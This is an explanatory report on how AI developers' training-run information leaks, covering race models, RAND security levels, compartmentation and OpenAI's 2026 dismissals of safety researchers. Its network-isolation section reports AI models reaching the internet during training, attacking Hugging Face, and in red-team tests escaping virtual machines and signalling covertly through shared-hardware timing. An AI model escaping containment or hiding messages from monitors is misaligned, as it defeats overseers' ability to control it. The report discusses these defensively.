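Some leaks are about an AI's dangers. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves, for example by patching software. But a rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up.

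In one of Ding's worked examples, the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. The rival speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings, so on average a warning lowers the chance by 3 − 0.61 × 4, or about 0.6 points. The rival does not speed up every time, partly because advanced laboratories, which have the most to lose from a chase, stay silent more often. The rival knows this and so reads less into a warning.

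A leak discloses findings without the laboratory's choosing to. If dangerous findings leak from advanced laboratories as readily as from others, the rival in this example always speeds up. A leak that everyone sees then raises the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point, because defenders still respond, while a theft that only the rival knows about raises it by 4. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether defenders find out too.

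### How a leak can lower the risk

A leak can correct a developer's mistaken fear that it is behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 such missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information about Soviet forces might have prevented a dangerous build-up.

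The report that OpenAI's Orion model had disappointed some staff could have calmed a rival that feared OpenAI was pulling away in the same way, though there is no evidence that it did. The truth does not always calm a rival, however. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States had treated speed as a low priority for its own satellite programme. The launch showed that the United States was behind but close, and it had a satellite in orbit four months later.

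Leaks can also help competitors slow down together, since neither wants to slow down while the other secretly continues. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that could hold their AI to the pace of safety research, which advances at a fraction g of full speed. New models stay hidden for a period L. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of

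L × (1 − g).

If g is 0.5 and models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. When the risk of disaster is moderate, firms can sustain joint restraint only if L is short enough. L makes no difference when the risk is low, because firms race anyway, or when it is high enough that they can hold back together anyway. A leak about a hidden model effectively shortens L, but companies can't plan around leaks, so deliberately exchanging progress measures would be a more dependable way to shorten it.

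Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always make a race safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop developing for good, each of which learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes. But when each firm has only moderate trust that the other will ever stop, a somewhat shorter delay can make an early stop less likely, because each is tempted to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If the delay is shorter still, stopping early becomes worthwhile again.

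Some leaks could spread a safety method. Suppose both teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues learn a method that halves the delay caused by any given level of safety. The leader can then choose a safety level of 2 × Δ ÷ e instead of Δ ÷ e. If the lead Δ is 0.2 and the enmity e is 0.4, the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 1, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero. Real methods are unlikely to work that well, and Bostrom expects developers to share safety work fairly openly anyway, so a leak may add little.

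A public leak, unlike a secret theft, can also expose a dangerous design to criticism. The article about Astra let outside researchers object to the design before OpenAI released the model, although it may have encouraged copying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes such public debate harder.

### Which kinds of information raise the risk

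A leak is most likely to raise the risk when it gives a working method to a close rival with enough chips to use it. The method shortens the leader's lead regardless of what either company believes about the other. The main exception is a method that makes safety easier to achieve. The newest methods for getting more from the same compute probably deserve the most protection, for public safety as well as commercial reasons.

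Working detail can have a similar effect by helping developers with chips but little experience join the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know each other's capabilities, µ = 2 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team cutting corners.

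The danger of leaking a record of failure depends on what failed. A record showing that a data mix stopped helping saves a rival compute, so it may make the race closer. If a training method taught a model to deceive its testers, a rival that learned of this could avoid the same mistake. The developer that owns the records may want to keep both failures secret, but the public has a reason to want other developers to know about the deception.

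The scale of a training run mostly indicates who is ahead, so disclosing it could make the race more or less dangerous. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute could have persuaded a rival that it needed fewer chips to catch up than it had thought, or that its methods were further behind than it had feared. The models don't establish in general which conclusion would make the rival take more risks.

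News of a model's existence or release date can raise the risk by changing a rival's schedule. A company that launches two months earlier than planned may have to drop two months of testing. Even the short notice rivals got from the leaked Mythos draft could have been enough for one to cut back a round of tests.

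## Limiting who can see it, inside the company and at suppliers

Rivals could read about Mythos early because a website system made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private. Anthropic could avoid a repeat by changing that default. Other leaks take more work to prevent, because the information is in engineers' code, messages and memories.

Weights are easier to guard than know-how. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops. RAND's companion report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), covers "algorithmic insights", or the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. It concludes that isolating these completely is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. It recommends compartmentation as the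 main defence, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what their work needs.

### Choosing which attacker to plan for

Both RAND reports match five security levels to five kinds of attacker. The table lists the attackers and some of the controls that the 2026 report adds to protect methods. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Some controls added for methods | Burden on daily work |
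|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection on laptops and networks | Small |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted laptops, exit procedures | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal labels and compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
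| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Encryption between compartments, travel rules, soundproof rooms | Heavy |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work | Very heavy, after years of preparation |

RAND puts disgruntled employees and industrial spies at level 3, so a developer worried mainly about commercial rivals would aim for that level. A company can also mix levels, for instance by choosing level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The levels rest largely on the judgement of twenty experts whom RAND consulted in 2025, so they are more useful for finding measures a company has overlooked than for estimating its odds of stopping a given attacker.

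### Listing and labelling the information

A company can start with its ranking of how much each item would save a rival. At level 3, RAND recommends turning such rankings into formal labels, like "restricted" and "highly restricted", that determine where a file may go and who must approve access.

The label should apply to the information itself as well as the file that contains it. At the firm that translates Italian recipes, the discovery that one tiramisu recipe ruined the first training run is recorded in the run log and a chat message, and several people remember it. Restricting access to the log would still leave the chat message readable. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to assign particular controls to particular types of insight.

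Labelling files mainly helps prevent accidental exposure, and only if software enforces the labels. Some of the Google documents that Scale AI exposed were already marked confidential, yet anyone with the link could read them. A file system can check the label and block copying to an unapproved folder or cloud service. But text pasted into a new document loses its label. According to his US indictment, Linwei Ding, the engineer later convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. RAND's level 3 therefore includes limits on copying and pasting.

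Labelling takes staff time, and it becomes useless if cautious people mark everything "highly restricted". A company can check whether labelling works by searching its unlabelled files for a few distinctive facts that should appear only in labelled ones, such as the exact proportions of its data mix.

### Restricting access by project

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes one method, which OpenAI staff called "information tenting". People working on o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues cleared for the project. OpenAI also introduced biometric checks.

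According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI sped up this work after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but tenting would not have prevented that, since distillation needs only a model's outputs. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it was not responding to any specific breach. Tenting would have been more useful in 2023, when a hacker read about the design of OpenAI's technology on an internal forum.

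Compartments reduce the damage from a leak more than they reduce the chance of one. Suppose 200 employees all know the same ten secret methods, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of giving away everything they know. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18 percent,

and any leak exposes all ten methods. If the company divides the staff into ten groups of twenty, with one method each, the chance of at least one leak is still 18 percent. But each method now has only a 2 percent chance of getting out, and the expected loss falls from 1.8 methods a year to 0.2. The sums assume that people leak independently of one another. A patient journalist or spy can still collect pieces from several groups, as Patel and Wong's many sources on GPT-4 suggest.

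RAND's compartments become stricter with each level. At level 2, managers share sensitive results with fewer people. At level 3, each compartment has a codename, a list of members, its own confidentiality agreement and monitoring of what enters and leaves. At level 4, encryption stops even an administrator of one compartment from reading another. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

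AI tools can bypass these access limits. An internal coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may show users material they aren't allowed to see. Companies can address this by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it, but that makes it less helpful. A model trained on internal research notes is harder to restrict, because it may repeat them to anyone who uses it. RAND recommends reviewing any such training and keeping the resulting model inside the same security boundary.

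The first sign that a compartment is failing is often a conversation in which people outside the project know its codename and latest results. In access records, the typical sign is one account copying material from several compartments into one place.

### Separating and logging run records

Run logs are difficult to restrict because engineers need them at short notice. If a run on 8,192 chips, the number Microsoft AI used, stops overnight and the engineer on duty waits an hour for permission to read the log, the company wastes 8,192 chip-hours. That costs about $12,000 to $25,000 at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu used in their estimates.

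A company can reduce the risk without causing such delays by storing the parts of the record separately. An engineer repairing a failed network link needs the crash reports but not the data mix or the test scores. Under RAND's level 3, a system would combine the sensitive parts only when a job needs them and delete the combined copy afterwards. Administrators would get extra rights for a stated task and a limited time. In an emergency, a company could give the engineer access immediately and review it the next day.

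These measures limit what a spy can take with a single stolen account, and they create records of employees' activity. Somebody has to review those records, and they can be false. The Ding indictment alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was working there while he was in China. Comparing badge records with network records can expose this, because an employee whose badge shows him at work in California should not be logging in from Beijing.

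### Controlling what leaves the network

Weights have one natural protection, which is their size. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, as the unconfirmed leak indicated, and each took two bytes, the file would be 3.6 terabytes. The time needed to move a file is

time = size ÷ rate.

If a company allows only one megabyte per second to leave the systems that hold the weights, copying the weights file takes about 42 days, and someone will probably notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. But ten megabytes of a run log can still leave in ten seconds, and a sentence describing the best new method can leave almost instantly. Limiting the rate therefore does very little to protect training-run information, so a company has to control what data can leave and where it can go.

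The strictest control is to keep systems offline. The Decoder reports that by mid-2025 OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, to protect the weights. But models in training could still use the internet. On 20 September 2026, one of them got online during a training run through a misconfigured DNS server, which turns web names into addresses. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). On 23 October it announced that its frontier models would train with a stored copy of the web from then on.

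OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents the change as a way to contain models. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face two months before the September incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also treats isolation during research as a way to control what models do.

Replacing live web access with a stored copy still helps somewhat with secrecy. A model working on a training task can often see code, files and test questions, and without a connection it can't post them anywhere, even if a malicious web page has manipulated it. Malicious software in the same environment also loses its easiest way to send data out. The stored copy also hides what the model looks up. When a model searches the live web, the sites it visits can see its requests, and thousands of requests about tax law would suggest what the developer is training it to do.

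The change does not prevent leaks through laptops, chat messages, suppliers or microphones behind televisions. The isolation is also incomplete, because OpenAI's tests still need some outside links to run and to let staff watch them. If an outside company provides the monitoring, as Datadog did for Microsoft AI, run records go to that company through such a link.

OpenAI tested the new boundaries by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. Some escaped the small virtual machines confining them. Others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI fixed flaws and added monitoring for the hidden signals. It said the models found no easy way out that its monitors would miss.

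Slow hidden channels are a bigger threat to methods than to weights. At an assumed one bit per second, sending 3.6 terabytes would take about 900,000 years, while a 100-character sentence would take 13 minutes. The signals OpenAI found ran between its own machines, so a thief would still need a way to get the message outside.

Anthropic took a similar step on 9 October 2026, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier would probably also catch some attempts to send out files. It wouldn't catch an employee who emails the same files without using a model, so a company needs separate software to scan outgoing mail and uploads.

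Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, wherever they are. He doubts that the security benefit would justify the cost for a company acting alone, according to Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. OpenAI's solution is less drastic, because it takes the training environment offline but leaves the researchers where they are. At Anthropic, some teams moved to security work and had to meet set criteria before they could return to their usual jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

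### Screening and briefing staff

The experts RAND consulted worried most about people. They considered employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties a major risk that technical controls can't remove. Training is the cheapest remedy, and RAND includes it at level 2. It works best with specific examples. An engineer who knows that the number of chips and the length of a run together reveal the training compute is less likely to mention either.

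Screening new employees begins at level 3. It can find false credentials or undisclosed ties, but it can't predict who will change their mind after two years. OpenAI had reportedly tightened its vetting by July 2025. Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty to planting a recorder at the company, joined the same year, and it is not publicly known whether he went through the tighter vetting.

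Level 3 also includes software that looks for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden interest in other teams' files. Because thieves are rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose one of 3,000 employees is stealing information, and the software flags that person and 1 percent of everyone else. The security team gets about 31 names, and 30 of those people are innocent. An alarm is therefore a reason to check records quietly before accusing anyone.

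At level 4, staff would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and submit publications and social media posts for review. They would also have to take holidays, because some schemes are discovered only when the person running them is away. Such rules could drive away the researchers whose knowledge the company wants to protect, and those researchers would then take it to a rival.

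### Binding suppliers and cloud hosts

A contract can forbid a supplier to share information, but it can't prevent a breach like the one at Mercor. A developer can limit what a breach would expose by dividing a large order so that no supplier sees all of it, leaving out the reason for the order, and requiring the supplier to delete finished work soon after delivery.

Splitting a data order into smaller ones and not telling suppliers what the data are for makes the data more expensive, since several small orders usually cost more than a large one and suppliers work better when they know the purpose. Excluding every supplier that also works for a rival would leave few to choose from.

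Rival developers can use the same testing firm. On 29 July 2026, the AI security firm Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test environment had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular, according to Tarre (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*. The incidents concerned what the models did online, not a leak of training-run information, but they show that one company was testing two rivals' models at the same time and that its mistakes could affect both.

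A developer has to trust even the outside firms that help improve its security. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would help attack its defences. The researchers could learn where those defences are weak.

The most useful terms in a contract with a cloud host cover who may read the tenant's files and who holds the encryption keys. These terms can't hide from the host how many chips the tenant uses, because the host bills for the chips.

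A developer is usually the last to learn of a breach at a supplier, so the contract should require the supplier to report any breach promptly. The developer can also mark the copies it sends so that it can trace a leak. RAND lists planted false details, which it calls "canary traps", at level 4. With four harmless details in two versions each, the developer can make 2^4 = 16 different copies and give each recipient a different one. The details have to survive in the leaked copy, and they must not mislead legitimate users.

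### Planning for departures

RAND's experts rated former employees as a feasible route even for the weakest attackers, so level 2 includes a basic exit procedure. The company promptly ends the person's access to its systems and buildings, takes back devices, asks the person to confirm that no company material remains in personal accounts, and repeats which obligations continue. This costs little, and it makes a later claim of misunderstanding harder to believe, because the company told the person on leaving what counts as secret.

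Many people who take files do it before they resign, so exit procedures can come too late. The usual sign is a large download in the last weeks of employment. The company may find it only by looking back through its access records, which is another reason to keep them for months.

A company can't erase what a departing employee remembers, but it can make that knowledge less valuable by delaying their move to a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to agreements that kept them from joining a competitor for up to a year, on full pay. Since rivals have reproduced important methods within months, a year's delay could remove most of the value of knowing a single method, though general skill would stay valuable for longer. California doesn't enforce such agreements, so a company there would have to rely on moving people off its newest projects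 once they give notice, which doesn't help if they leave without notice.

### What the standards cover

The two RAND reports differ most in the ways they list for information to escape. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the 2024 report by the firm whose chief executive co-wrote it, lists 38 ways to attack weights, and the 2026 report lists 44. Five of the six additions rely on people or on spying on them: former employees, drawing information out of someone in conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

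RAND cannot make developers follow either report, so developers' own promises and legal requirements matter more. The table shows what each document covers.

| Document | Weights | Algorithmic secrets | Run logs | Data held by suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, weights (2024) | Main subject | Protected only where the same measure guards both | Protected only where the same measure guards both | Suppliers matter as a way to reach the weights |
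| RAND, methods (2026) | Through the 2024 levels, which a company should meet first | Main subject | Covered if they reveal a method | Suppliers listed as a route; raw datasets outside the scope |
| Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks (2025 versions) | Main subject of the security rules | No separate target | No separate target | Anthropic's covers models on other companies' systems |
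| EU AI Act, recital 115 | Named | "Algorithms" named | Not named | "Data sets" named, wherever they are |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Detailed duties | General security measures only | General security measures only | No duty specific to data suppliers |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Run logs are a borderline case in RAND's 2026 report. Its definition covers methods that "materially improve" AI systems, which seems to exclude records of failed experiments. A few lines later, the definition extends to all know-how that could meaningfully speed up someone else's progress, which would include many failures. The report also mentions logs by name in a rule on encrypting laptops and drives. A company that follows the report should decide explicitly that the definition includes failed experiments.

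The European rules become narrower as they become more detailed. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, which explains that duty but is not binding by itself, mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, concentrates on "model parameters", another name for weights. Companies that sign it agree to keep a register of every place that stores unreleased parameters, encrypt them, and check the background of people who could get access to them. The Code would not require that check for a researcher who knows why five large runs failed but can't open the weights.

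The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The exemption makes sense for weights, because a thief would have no reason to steal them, but the methods behind the weaker model might still be valuable, for instance if it was unusually cheap to train.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Kaplan's article, most Claude models released in 2026 used less, so some of them may not be covered.

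Developers' own promises also focus on protecting model weights. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (June 2024) emphasises this, and the security rules in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks aim to prevent weight theft. These documents change often. Anthropic has since revised its policy, and OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for data centres that the strongest states might attack. It could protect the records stored there, but much training-run information is in offices and at suppliers.

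Most of these rules are about weights, but some protect other information too. The EU Code's general measures against phishing, malicious software and unpatched programs also protect any run log on the same network. The clearest omissions are what staff know and what suppliers hold. Lawmakers may have left these out because someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can use it the same day, while someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and skilled staff. Weights deserve priority if the aim is to prevent immediate misuse. The omissions are harder to defend if the aim is also to keep a close rival from catching up, because a method may help with several generations of models.

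### What compartmentation costs research and safety

Compartments can make a company repeat its own mistakes. If the recipe firm's data team isn't allowed to tell its model designers about the tiramisu problem, the designers could blame the architecture for a failure caused by the data, and pay for tests they don't need. Even a small effect can be expensive at a large developer. OpenAI, for example, spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. If compartments had made that spending 1 percent less productive, they would have wasted $50 million, and would have had to prevent at least that much loss to be worthwhile.

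Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts mostly agreed that strict controls are effective but burdensome, and disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the burden. RAND expects controls to hinder work noticeably from level 3 upwards, and thinks the ban on belonging to two top compartments is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. Strict controls are easier to justify for a handful of methods that took enormous training runs to find than for everything a company knows.

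Competition makes it harder for one company to accept that burden alone. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a developer that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't, and that it bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. The second point is weaker for methods than for weights. A company that paid to discover a method bears much of the loss if a rival steals it, so the company already has a commercial reason to protect the method.

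The objection about safety staff is more serious. A design such as recurrent depth is valuable to a rival and also affects how well people can monitor the model. If only the design team knows about it, the people responsible for safety may learn of it after the training run, when changing it would be expensive. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's tents kept any safety staff from information they needed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, suggests they would need a good deal. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and staff can't argue convincingly that a run is safe without knowing what is new about the model.

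One solution is to give a few safety reviewers access to every compartment. The company would have to vet and monitor them most closely, since they would be the most valuable people for a spy to recruit. This works up to level 4, but RAND's level 5 rules out people who belong to several top compartments. A company at that level could put a separate reviewer in each compartment. Those reviewers could object to a dangerous design in their own area, and RAND's whistleblower protections, which start at level 2, would help them do so safely. They could still miss a danger that appears only when the company combines two designs that each look harmless alone.

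## Responding to a suspected leak: inquiry, reporting and the courts

A safety reviewer worried about a new design may want to discuss it with an outside expert, and their employer may treat that conversation as a leak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 after such a dispute. The case is one of the few public examples of how a leading developer responds to a suspected leak, although the two sides disagree about most of what happened.

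### Working out what leaked, and from whom

A company that suspects a leak has to stop it, for example by closing an open folder or cancelling a stolen password, and save the evidence. Many systems delete their access records after a few weeks, so someone needs to turn off the deletion. Staff can then compare the leaked text with internal documents. If it repeats an error that appears in only one draft, it probably came from someone who had that draft.

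Suppose a food blog reveals that the recipe firm drops every recipe longer than 700 words, and that copies of a tiramisu recipe ruined its first training run. Twelve people know about the limit, nine know about the tiramisu, and three know both. If the blogger had one source, that person is one of the three. If the blogger had two, each could be any of the 12 + 9 − 3 = 18 people who know at least one of the facts. Patel and Wong wrote that their account of GPT-4 came from many sources, so a company that questions only the people who knew everything may question the wrong ones.

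The company also has to decide whether to reply in public. If it denies one detail and skips another, it suggests that the second is correct. OpenAI's reply to the report about Astra gave competitors a rough limit on the model's depth that was not in the report.

### OpenAI's search for the source of the Astra report

The inquiry reportedly began with The Information's article of 1 September 2026, which described the design of OpenAI's unreleased Astra model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Wall Street Journal into what followed. During September, OpenAI's security team called Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model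 designs to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, partly in messages set to disappear.

In California, an employer generally may not ask to see an employee's personal messages, but it may ask for those it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Whether OpenAI had reasonable grounds to ask would depend on the evidence it already held, which it has not published.

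News reports disagree about when the dismissals took place. OpenAI most likely dismissed the three researchers between Monday 28 and Wednesday 30 September, though early on 1 October is possible. Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had called him in the week before. According to 新智元's *奥特曼开掉3人，OpenAI又出大事了* (2026), word of the departures reached X on the morning of 1 October. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried the company's statement by 11:04 a.m. San Francisco time that day. Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, which is when the news broke. It also wrongly places them after the arrest of the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI, which took place on 9 October.

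OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three fired safety researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A spokesperson later told TechCrunch of a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, the company did not answer directly but shared an internal memo in which a research leader praised them and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

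Reports also differ about what information was involved. 新智元 relays a claim that some of it concerned OpenAI's infrastructure and went to an organisation that tests AI models, while Free Press Journal describes model designs and names Greenblatt. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI alleges several violations.

### What the researchers say

The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. They denied being the source of The Information's article or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also posted a separate account of the dismissal, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

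Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He says the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, he believed he was following company policy, and the policies for that investigation "were being developed in real time".

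Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her access to the mailbox for recruiting and didn't act on her request to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The letter says he had the support of executives and board members, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports Balesni's view that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

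Greenblatt has also denied wrongdoing. His work makes the evidence harder to interpret, because Redwood took part in the Hugging Face investigation alongside METR, and 新智元 reports that Korbak was the contact for both. Some messages between Korbak and Redwood were therefore part of an authorised project, and an investigator would need to know which messages went beyond it. Disappearing messages make this difficult and also erase anything that might have cleared the sender. Dates matter too, because a message about Astra's looped design would have revealed much less after 1 September than before it.

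OpenAI did not accuse the three of being The Information's source in any of its early October statements. An inquiry that started with the article may have ended in dismissals for other conduct that investigators found along the way. That conduct may have been serious, but searching the phones and mailboxes of people whose job includes talking to outsiders is likely to reveal something that breaks the rules, read strictly. Some of the disputed facts should be easy to check. For example, Wang's request to the IT department and her message to the executive would both have dates. Bot Mutiny found no report that an outside reviewer had tested either side's account.

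### The warnings of a chilling effect

The letter says that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or reduce outside auditors' access. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports their broader accusation that the company punished them for being outspoken, which OpenAI disputes.

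Nobody has measured the effect on the staff who remain, and the three have an interest in describing it as large. Whoever is right about the facts, if employees don't know which conversation led to the dismissals, the cautious ones will avoid any that look similar, including some that OpenAI wants them to have. OpenAI said in the memo that it agrees with the researchers' requests to keep its models monitorable and to place outside safety auditors within the company, but those auditors will learn little if staff are afraid to answer their questions.

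The article helped outsiders question the company. Eight days after it appeared, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter asking what the company had done to assess whether "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its AI agents. The office could hardly have asked about the design so soon if nobody had disclosed it. The article may also have helped rivals, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for its source.

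A company can reduce the conflict by writing down, before any leak, which outsiders its safety staff may talk to, about what, and through which channel. The rules have to exist before an investigation begins so that employees can follow them. Staff should keep their messages to these outsiders for a set period. OpenAI could also have given each researcher a written reason and let someone outside the security team review the decision, without having to publish any secrets.

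### The 2024 dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. The Information broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner was on the team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

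Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

He also believed that an earlier memo, which argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, had counted against him. He sent it to the board after what he called a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays his claim that OpenAI told him the memo was why it dismissed him for the leak instead of only warning him. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

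In both 2024 and 2026, safety researchers had shown something to outside researchers and believed this was acceptable, and OpenAI gave the public too little detail for anyone to judge. But the document Aschenbrenner described in the 2024 case concerned plans, and by his account he shared it openly for feedback. In 2026, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing on model designs, which a rival could use, and some of the messages had disappeared. If that suspicion was correct, the company had a stronger case in 2026 than it appears to have had in 2024.

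### Whom to tell

The "major security incident" Aschenbrenner referred to was apparently the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum, which the public learned of only in July 2024. OpenAI had not disclosed it because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. Many breach laws make the same distinction, because they exist to protect the people whose data a company holds, not the company's own secrets.

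The table shows whether various rules would require a developer to report a similar theft today.

| Rule | What must be reported | Would a theft like the one in 2023 count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Tampering with, access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury; certain other safety incidents | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it led to such harm |
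| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Also serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, within five days | Unclear |
| US stock-market rules | Breaches that matter to investors in a listed company, within four business days of deciding that they do | Only at a listed company, and only if material |
| Data-protection laws | Exposure of personal data | Only if the forum held personal data that the law covers |

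Under SB 53's provision on model weights, the theft of a frontier model's weights becomes reportable only once someone has been hurt. Unpublished methods and run logs do not appear in that provision. The European Code comes closer to covering them, because a hacked forum could count as a serious breach involving a model if the messages revealed enough about it. But the Code's examples concern attacks on the model and theft of its parameters, and a company could reasonably argue that a discussion of the design is neither.

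The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 could also apply. It will require companies in sectors such as information technology to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once the federal cybersecurity agency's final rule takes effect, and the agency had postponed that rule to 2026. The draft rule covered any substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems, so it could cover a theft of methods if the developer is subject to it.

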